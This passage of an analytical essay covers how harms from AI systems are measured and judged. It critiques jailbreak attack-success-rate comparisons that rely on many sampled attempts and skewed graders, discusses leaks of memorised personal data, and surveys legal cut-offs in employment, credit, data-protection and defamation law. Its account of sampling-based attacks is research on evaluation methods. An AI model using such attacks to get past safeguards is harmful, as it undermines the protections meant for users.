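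They often do not, according to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). The paper sets two conditions for a meaningful comparison: the estimands, the true quantities behind the two rates, must be comparable, and each test must measure its estimand accurately. Wallach and colleagues set out a path from a broad concept to a number, and the paper applies it to attacks.

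One published comparison failed the first condition. It reported a success rate of 89% for a new attack and 31% for an established one. But the grader judged only one reply per request for the older attack, while for the new one it judged the most harmful-looking of 392 replies, as picked by software. If each try has a 1% chance of getting a harmful reply, 392 tries have a 98% chance of getting at least one. The new attack might still be better, but we can't tell from these figures. Chouldechova and colleagues compare the mistake to a medical trial that measures two-year survival for patients on a new drug and three-year survival for everyone else.

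If a tester makes 392 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests, an "attack success rate" of 89% means that at least one attempt worked for 89 of the requests. The name is easy to misread as meaning that 89% of the 39,200 attempts worked.

Measuring an attack's effect also requires a baseline, the success rate of the same requests without the attack. Another study tested 17 attacks with about 50 tries per request, but its baseline was a single try of each plain request. For one model, the best attack scored 88% and the baseline was 31%. When Chouldechova and colleagues tried each plain request 50 times, 83% of the requests produced at least one reply that was graded harmful. The 88% and 83% figures come from different graders, so the difference between them is uncertain, but much of the attacks' apparent power may have come from the number of tries.

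The requests in the same study were supposed to violate AI companies' policies, but some were harmless, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests in the political activities category. They judged seven to be borderline and two clearly acceptable. A model that answered all ten would have a high attack success rate, even though most of its answers would not be clear violations.

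A grader can make two equally safe models look different, even if its overall accuracy is the same on both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half the attacks on each of two models truly succeed, and the grader is right about 80% of the replies from each. With the first model, it correctly counts 76% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 16% of failed ones, so the measured success rate is 46%. With the second, it correctly counts 90% and wrongly counts 30%, so the measured rate is 60% and the second model wrongly appears easier to attack.

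Testers can still use attacks to prove that something can happen. Chouldechova and colleagues note that people often use such tests as an "existence proof", to find examples of bad behaviour that nobody had anticipated. For that purpose, a single success is enough, as it is for a software vulnerability. The conditions apply once someone turns the successes into a rate and compares it with another rate.

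### Why leaked personal data belongs to both kinds

Leaked personal data is both a security failure and a graded harm. If a bank's chatbot shows one customer another customer's account details, that single record proves a breach of confidentiality, and the bank doesn't need statistics to act on it. But one record is almost no evidence of how many other customers are at risk. To find that out, the bank has to estimate how often the chatbot leaks records.

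The more useful approach depends on the cause. If the chatbot's software failed to check who was logged in, a patch can fix the problem for everyone, and a good first test of the patch is to repeat the original demonstration. If the model memorised the details during training, it may still reveal them in response to another prompt after one is blocked, and it may have memorised other people's details too.

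Vendors' policies reflect some of this difference. They accepted unauthorised access to data in all nine mentions, but accepted data leakage, which Piao and colleagues class as a problem of the model itself, in four of six. The numbers are too small to show a firm pattern.

Suppose a company has a million customers' records in its training data. A tester picks 10,000 of these customers at random, tries one suitable prompt for each, and gets three people's real details. Further checks show that all three sets of details were memorised. The company has three breaches to deal with. The estimated rate is 0.03%, with a confidence interval from about 0.01% to 0.09%, so the same kind of test would expose roughly 100 to 900 of the million customers. If the company blocks only the three prompts, a retest with those prompts will find nothing, but nearly all the others will still be exposed. The tester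 has to draw a new sample to find out whether the wider problem has gone.

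## Legal and practical cut-offs that turn a measure into a verdict

If a model exposes the details of an estimated 100 to 900 customers in a million, someone still has to decide how much exposure is too much before the company knows whether it may keep using the model. Lawmakers, regulators and courts have set cut-offs for some graded harms, but these cut-offs differ in kind. One is a ratio of 0.8, another is the word "insignificant", and defamation law has no cut-off for the error rate.

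### The four-fifths rule

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US federal law against job discrimination, adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* in 1978 with three other US agencies. Under the guidelines, the agencies generally treat an adverse impact ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence that a hiring procedure has an adverse impact. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers.

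A ratio below 0.8 does not by itself make a procedure illegal. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, sets out the three steps of a lawsuit over disparate impact, the legal term for a practice that disadvantages a group whether or not anyone intended it. The applicant must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity, and the four-fifths rule bears only on this step. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

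The four-fifths rule is unreliable for small employers. Suppose an employer has 20 applicants from each of two groups and gives every applicant the same 50% chance of being selected. One group's selection rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's about 46% of the time. With 1,000 applicants in each group, this would almost never happen.

The result also depends on which stage of selection one measures. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of White candidates passed a written test for promotion, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 22.9% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the White ones, so the process as a whole favoured Black candidates. The Supreme Court held that this final result was no defence, because the test had shut out individual candidates. An employer that screens résumés with a model and then interviews those who pass could likewise have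 a low ratio for the model's screening and a high one for final hires.

### Statistical significance as a rival cut-off

Courts have never treated the four-fifths rule as binding, and many prefer to ask whether chance could explain the gap. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about jury selection, the Supreme Court suggested that a difference of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random. Courts have since used this standard in employment cases. Two standard deviations correspond roughly to the usual 5% significance level.

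The table applies both cut-offs to invented employers, using the test for a difference between two rates.

| Applicants in each group | Selection rates | Ratio | $z$ | Below four-fifths? | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% and 45% | 0.75 | 0.95 | Yes | No |
| 700 | 50% and 45% | 0.90 | 1.87 | No | No |
| 800 | 50% and 45% | 0.90 | 2.00 | No | Yes |
| 1,000 | 60% and 45% | 0.75 | 6.7 | Yes | Yes |

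The second and third employers treat applicants identically, but only the larger one fails the significance test. A large company can therefore fail because of a gap that would not be statistically significant at a small one.

In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), Black police officers challenged a drug test that used hair samples. About 1.3% of tests on Black officers and 0.3% of those on White officers came back positive. Over 98% of both groups passed, so the ratio of pass rates was about 0.99, far above four-fifths. The federal appeals court still held that the difference was enough for the first step of the claim because it was statistically significant, and declined to also require that the gap be large enough to matter in practice. As with mortgage approvals and denials, it matters which rates are compared, since Black officers were about four times as likely to fail.

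### Whether the 1978 guidelines still stand

The Office of Legal Counsel wrote in June 2026 that the guidelines were still in effect but unconstitutional. It objected mainly that they pressure employers to make decisions by race. An employer that fears a lawsuit over its numbers can protect itself by adjusting whom it hires until the numbers look right. The Office noted that almost every hiring practice has some adverse impact on some group, and that an employer often can't know whether its own practices do without measuring. It concluded that the guidelines bring race into nearly all employment decisions.

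The opinion is aimed specifically at the rules for validation, the process by which an employer shows that a test predicts performance at work. The guidelines list 34 essential items of documentation for one type of validation study, 19 for another and 25 for a third. Under the opinion's reading of the law, an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. That would make a low ratio much less of a legal risk for an employer, even if 0.8 remained the official cut-off.

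The opinion lacks the force of law, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), and employers can still lose disparate-impact cases under Title VII, the main federal statute on job discrimination. But the EEOC is unlikely to bring them. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* describes the agency's decision to stop investigations based on disparate impact. Its only Democratic commissioner criticised the decision because of the growing use of AI tools that may be biased.

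The EEOC also wants to withdraw the guidelines. Constangy's *The Big Ten* (2026) reports that on 3 July 2026 the agency sent the White House budget office ten planned actions, including a final rule to rescind the guidelines and a proposal to end the record-keeping they require. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* also describes a proposed rescission under White House review. The law firm Seyfarth notes that existing requirements stay in effect until the agency acts further. Even after a withdrawal, employers could have reason to keep calculating ratios, because some state laws may require data on race and sex, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*. If the four-fifths rule were withdrawn, courts could also still use statistical significance, which does not come from the guidelines.

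#### The Workday case

The most closely watched American lawsuit over AI hiring tools does not depend on whether the guidelines remain in force. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, let him sue Workday directly, reasoning that a software company can act as an employer's agent if the employer hands part of the hiring decision to the company's tools.

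In May 2025, Lin allowed the age-discrimination claim to go forward as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over can join. She considered whether these applicants had enough in common to proceed together, but did not decide whether Workday's tools disadvantage older people or, if they do, whether Workday has a defence. The Office of Legal Counsel expressly left age claims out of its opinion because the Constitution gives age less protection than race.

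Workday told the court that its software had been used to reject 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. With samples near that size, almost any difference between age groups would be statistically significant, so the parties would have to argue about how large the gap is and which tool caused it. The tool may be hard to identify, because employers can configure the software differently and make some of the decisions themselves.

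### Publishing a ratio without a passing mark

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires bias to be measured but sets no cut-off. An employer may use an automated tool that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish selection rates and adverse impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. A company could publish a ratio of 0.3, keep using the tool and still comply, though the figure might help a rejected applicant sue under another law.

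For tools that give scores, the city's rules replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This can hide a disparity among the top candidates. Suppose two equally large groups have bell-shaped score distributions whose averages are a quarter of a standard deviation apart. About 55% of one group and 45% of the other score above the median, a ratio of 0.82. But if the employer interviews only the top tenth, the ratio of selection rates is about 0.64. The published ratio would meet the four-fifths rule even though the ratio at the cut-off the employer actually uses would not.

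Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found only 18 had posted an audit. The others had not necessarily broken the law, since an employer can decide that its tool doesn't influence decisions enough to be covered. Outsiders usually can't check that judgment, so an employer with a poor ratio has a reason to conclude that the law doesn't apply to it.

### Credit after July 2026

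The change in US credit law removes a test for disparity rather than changing its cut-off. For almost 50 years, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, recognised an "effects test". Under this test, a lender could break the law through a neutral practice that disadvantaged a protected group, unless the practice met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet in a less disparate way. On 22 April 2026 the CFPB issued a rule, which took effect on 21 July, stating that the Act contains no such test. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the change, sets out the old and new wording in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*.

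Under the new rule, an approval gap of any size does not violate the regulation by itself. A neutral input can still be illegal if it stands in for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied it intending to help or hurt people on that basis. A lender that used ZIP codes to avoid Black applicants would break the law, but apparently a lender would not if its model learned the same pattern from repayment data without anyone intending it.

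Disparity measurements could still serve as evidence of intent. In employment cases, the Office of Legal Counsel accepts statistics as one factor from which a court can infer intentional discrimination. A paired test may now be more relevant than a raw gap, since it shows whether the sign of group membership itself changes the decision, but it doesn't show that anyone at the lender wanted that result.

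Housing law still covers unintended disparities. In 2015 the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. NCLC notes that the Act applies to mortgages, home equity loans and home improvement loans. The housing department adopted its own disparate-impact rule in 2013 (Federal Register, 2026) and proposed removing it in January 2026. Removing the rule would not overturn the Supreme Court's reading of the Act. Kelly (2026), in *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations*, advises housing providers to keep checking their policies for discriminatory effects even if the department removes the rule.

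State law is the main remaining protection against unintended disparities in credit cards, car loans and personal loans. NCLC says California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York have strong statutes, and New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that a disparate impact may be unlawful there. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September 2026 affirming that federal and state civil rights protections, including those in lending, remain enforceable. A lender with an adverse impact ratio of 0.75 could therefore face a federal claim over its mortgages, a state claim over its credit cards in New York, and possibly no claim over the same cards in a state with weaker law.

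Two lawsuits seek to overturn the credit rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed the first in Washington, DC, arguing among other things that the rule conflicts with the Act and that the CFPB did not properly answer the comments it received. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers, represented by NCLC and other groups, filed the second in Boston on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* described the new case as widening an ongoing legal battle. Judges do not have to accept the CFPB's reading of the Act, because the Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024. But a borrower who brings a disparate-impact claim under the Act now has to persuade a court that the regulator is wrong.

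### When is the likelihood of obtaining personal data "insignificant"?

European data-protection law applies to personal data but not to anonymous information, so it matters a great deal to a developer whether its model counts as anonymous. In its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous because it stores only numbers. The developer has to show an insignificant likelihood both that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model and that someone could obtain such data through queries, on purpose or by accident. The assessment must take account of all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

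The opinion gives no figure for "insignificant". Under its guidance, regulators should examine each case, including how the developer selected and cleaned the data, whether it used methods such as differential privacy, and how well the model resists attacks such as membership inference and attempts to make it reproduce its training data.

A regulator could use the extraction measure that Hayes and colleagues developed to express this standard as a number. It might say, for example, that nobody should have more than a 1% chance of extracting a particular person's phone number in 100,000 queries. The probability per query would then have to be below about one in ten million. To show this at 95% confidence for one person and one prompt, an outsider who could only sample replies would need about 30 million, none containing the phone number. The developer can calculate the probability directly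 from the model, so even such a strict limit is practical to check for any given prompt.

The developer would also have to decide how many people to test. If it drew 10,000 at random from a million in the training data and found nobody above the limit, up to about 0.03% of the million, or 300 people, could still be above it. The regulator would have to say whether 300 is insignificant. Those people might be easy to find, for example because their details appear on many web pages, so a careful test would sample such people more heavily. The test would also need a baseline for how often a model could get the details right by guessing.

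Failed attacks put no upper limit on the risk, and the limit from differential privacy can be too loose to help. A claim of anonymity will therefore rest in practice on a judgement about whether the developer tried the attacks a determined outsider would try. France's data regulator, the CNIL, took a similar approach in its 2025 guidance, which asks developers to test whether attackers can re-identify people from a model.

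A later ruling, *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), may affect who has to meet the standard. The EU's Court of Justice held that data with names replaced by codes may be personal for one organisation and not for another, depending on whether each can reasonably identify the people in it. The case did not concern AI, but its reasoning could help a company that only uses someone else's model through a restricted service. However, the Board's opinion also considers what other people could do.

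### When one false statement is enough

A person whom a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime can bring a claim without knowing the chatbot's hallucination rate. *Walters v. OpenAI* began in 2023, after a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit about gun regulation. ChatGPT replied that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit, and he sued for defamation over this one output.

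A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in Walters's defamation suit in May 2025. The judge held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, since ChatGPT had warned the journalist about its limits and he soon established that the claim was false. She also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI acted negligently or with actual malice, and that he had no recoverable damages. She did not base the ruling on such errors being rare.

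The general error rate was indirectly relevant to the question of fault. Walters argued that OpenAI knew ChatGPT made mistakes and released it anyway. The judge did not accept that this was enough to establish fault, and gave weight to OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors and warn users. Evidence of a high error rate for a specific kind of statement might be more persuasive. A court could more easily find negligence if a developer knew that its chatbot invented a criminal record in one of every five answers about private individuals and did nothing. The rulings so far don't establish what error rate would be high enough. Another court may have to consider similar questions in Robby Starbuck's case against Google.

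European law offers a different route, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires personal data to be accurate. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint with Norway's data regulator on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely replied that he had murdered two of his children and received a 21-year prison sentence. The answer also included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. The group argues that a small warning about possible mistakes does not satisfy the accuracy requirement. It asked the regulator to make OpenAI delete the defamatory output, adjust the model and pay a fine.

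Averaging errors across all answers would defeat the purpose of such a rule. A chatbot that makes one serious false accusation per million answers has a low error rate, but at a billion answers a day it would make about 1,000 such accusations daily. The regulation doesn't demand perfection, however. It requires "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data, and what is reasonable depends on cost and on what the developer can do. Blocking Holmen's name would stop the accusation against him but wouldn't make false accusations against other people less likely. Retraining the model might lower the rate for everyone and still leave a few people falsely accused.

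### For and against a fixed number

With a fixed cut-off, a company knows in advance what it has to achieve. An employer can calculate an adverse impact ratio in an afternoon, without a lawyer, and a regulator with few staff can check thousands of employers the same way. Arguing over a vague standard such as "insignificant" is expensive, which tends to favour the side with more money and data. Fixed cut-offs also limit officials' freedom to be lenient with some companies and harsh with others.

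Near the cut-off, however, the result is arbitrary. If an employer selects 500 of 1,000 applicants from one group and 400 of 1,000 from another, the ratio is exactly 0.80, or four-fifths. Selecting one fewer applicant from the second group would put it below the cut-off. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 0.73 to 0.88, which is too wide to tell whether the employer's true ratio is above or below 0.80. Using more grades, as AILuminate does, makes each step smaller, but the same problem remains at every boundary.

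Fixed cut-offs are also open to gaming. A lender that approves 50% of one group and 38% of another has a ratio of 0.76. It can raise the ratio to 0.81 by cutting the first group's approvals to 47%, which harms 30 of every thousand applicants in that group and helps nobody. Quotas are another way to meet a cut-off, and the one that most worries the Office of Legal Counsel. Cut-offs for other harms can be gamed in similar ways. A chatbot can pass a limit on false answers by abstaining on most questions. A company that submits an agent attack under OpenAI's 50% bounty rule gains from choosing a convenient number of attempts.

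Another weakness of ratios and rates is that they don't reflect scale. An employer that selects 95% of one group and 77% of another passes the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.81, although it selects 180 fewer people per thousand applicants from the second group. An employer that selects 5% and 3.9% fails with a ratio of 0.78, although the difference is 11 per thousand. Similarly, a limit of one harmful reply per million allows one a month from a small product and thousands a day from a very large one.

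### Weighing harm against the cost of reducing it

The main alternative is to ask whether a precaution would prevent more harm than it costs. American courts know this idea from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which Judge Learned Hand proposed that a person is negligent if a precaution costs less than the probability of the loss multiplied by its size. For a graded harm, let $N$ be the number of uses, $r_0$ and $r_1$ the rates of harm before and after the precaution, $s$ the average harm in each case and $C$ the full cost of the precaution. The developer should adopt it if

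$$N\,(r_0-r_1)\,s > C$$

Suppose a chatbot gives 10 million answers a month about named people, and one in a million contains a false accusation that does $20,000 of harm on average. A filter that stops eight of the ten accusations prevents $160,000 of harm a month. If it costs $100,000, including the value of the good answers it blocks, it is worth having. A second filter that costs $50,000 and stops one of the remaining two is not worth having, because it prevents only $20,000 of harm. For a company with a tenth of the traffic, the first filter would prevent only $16,000 of harm, so the company would not have to install it unless it cost much less.

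This method accounts for scale, avoids an arbitrary round-number cut-off, and directs money to where it prevents the most harm. But it depends on figures that nobody knows well. If the average harm is $5,000 instead of $20,000, the first filter prevents only $40,000 of harm and fails the test. The developer usually has the best data on rates and costs, and an interest in estimating low rates and high costs. The result is also hard to predict, because a court may do the calculation only after somebody has been hurt.

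There is also a moral objection to weighing harm against cost. The person falsely accused by the smaller company's chatbot suffers as much as anyone else, and may not accept that the company had too few users to justify protecting them. Adding up harm and cost also ignores who bears each. A discriminatory model might save a lender more than the refused applicants lose, but most people would not think that this makes the model acceptable. Weighing therefore works best for harms that people are generally willing to trade against cost, such as minor factual errors, and worst where the law protects an individual right.

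Disparate-impact law weighs harm and cost in a more limited way, by asking whether a less discriminatory alternative would serve the business as well. Neither side has to assign a monetary value to discrimination, but they still have to decide how much performance an employer or lender must give up. The Office of Legal Counsel's view is that an employer need not give up any. An alternative must be equally effective, with cost included, and the employer prevails if that is reasonably debatable. By that standard, the modellers who refused to consider a score of 0.49 in place of 0.50 were entitled to do so. Lenders that accept a loss of one or two percentage points have chosen a different cut-off for the same trade-off.

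Regulators can also apply a fixed cut-off first and weigh the trade-offs afterwards, which is how the four-fifths rule was designed to work. An employer whose ratio is too low must justify its procedure, and the justification depends on the job and the alternatives. If the cut-off only determines who must investigate further, an employer wrongly flagged near the line has to carry out a study but does not have a judgment made against it. A regulator could treat extraction tests similarly by publishing a probability above which a developer must examine whose data is at risk and what it would take to remove it.
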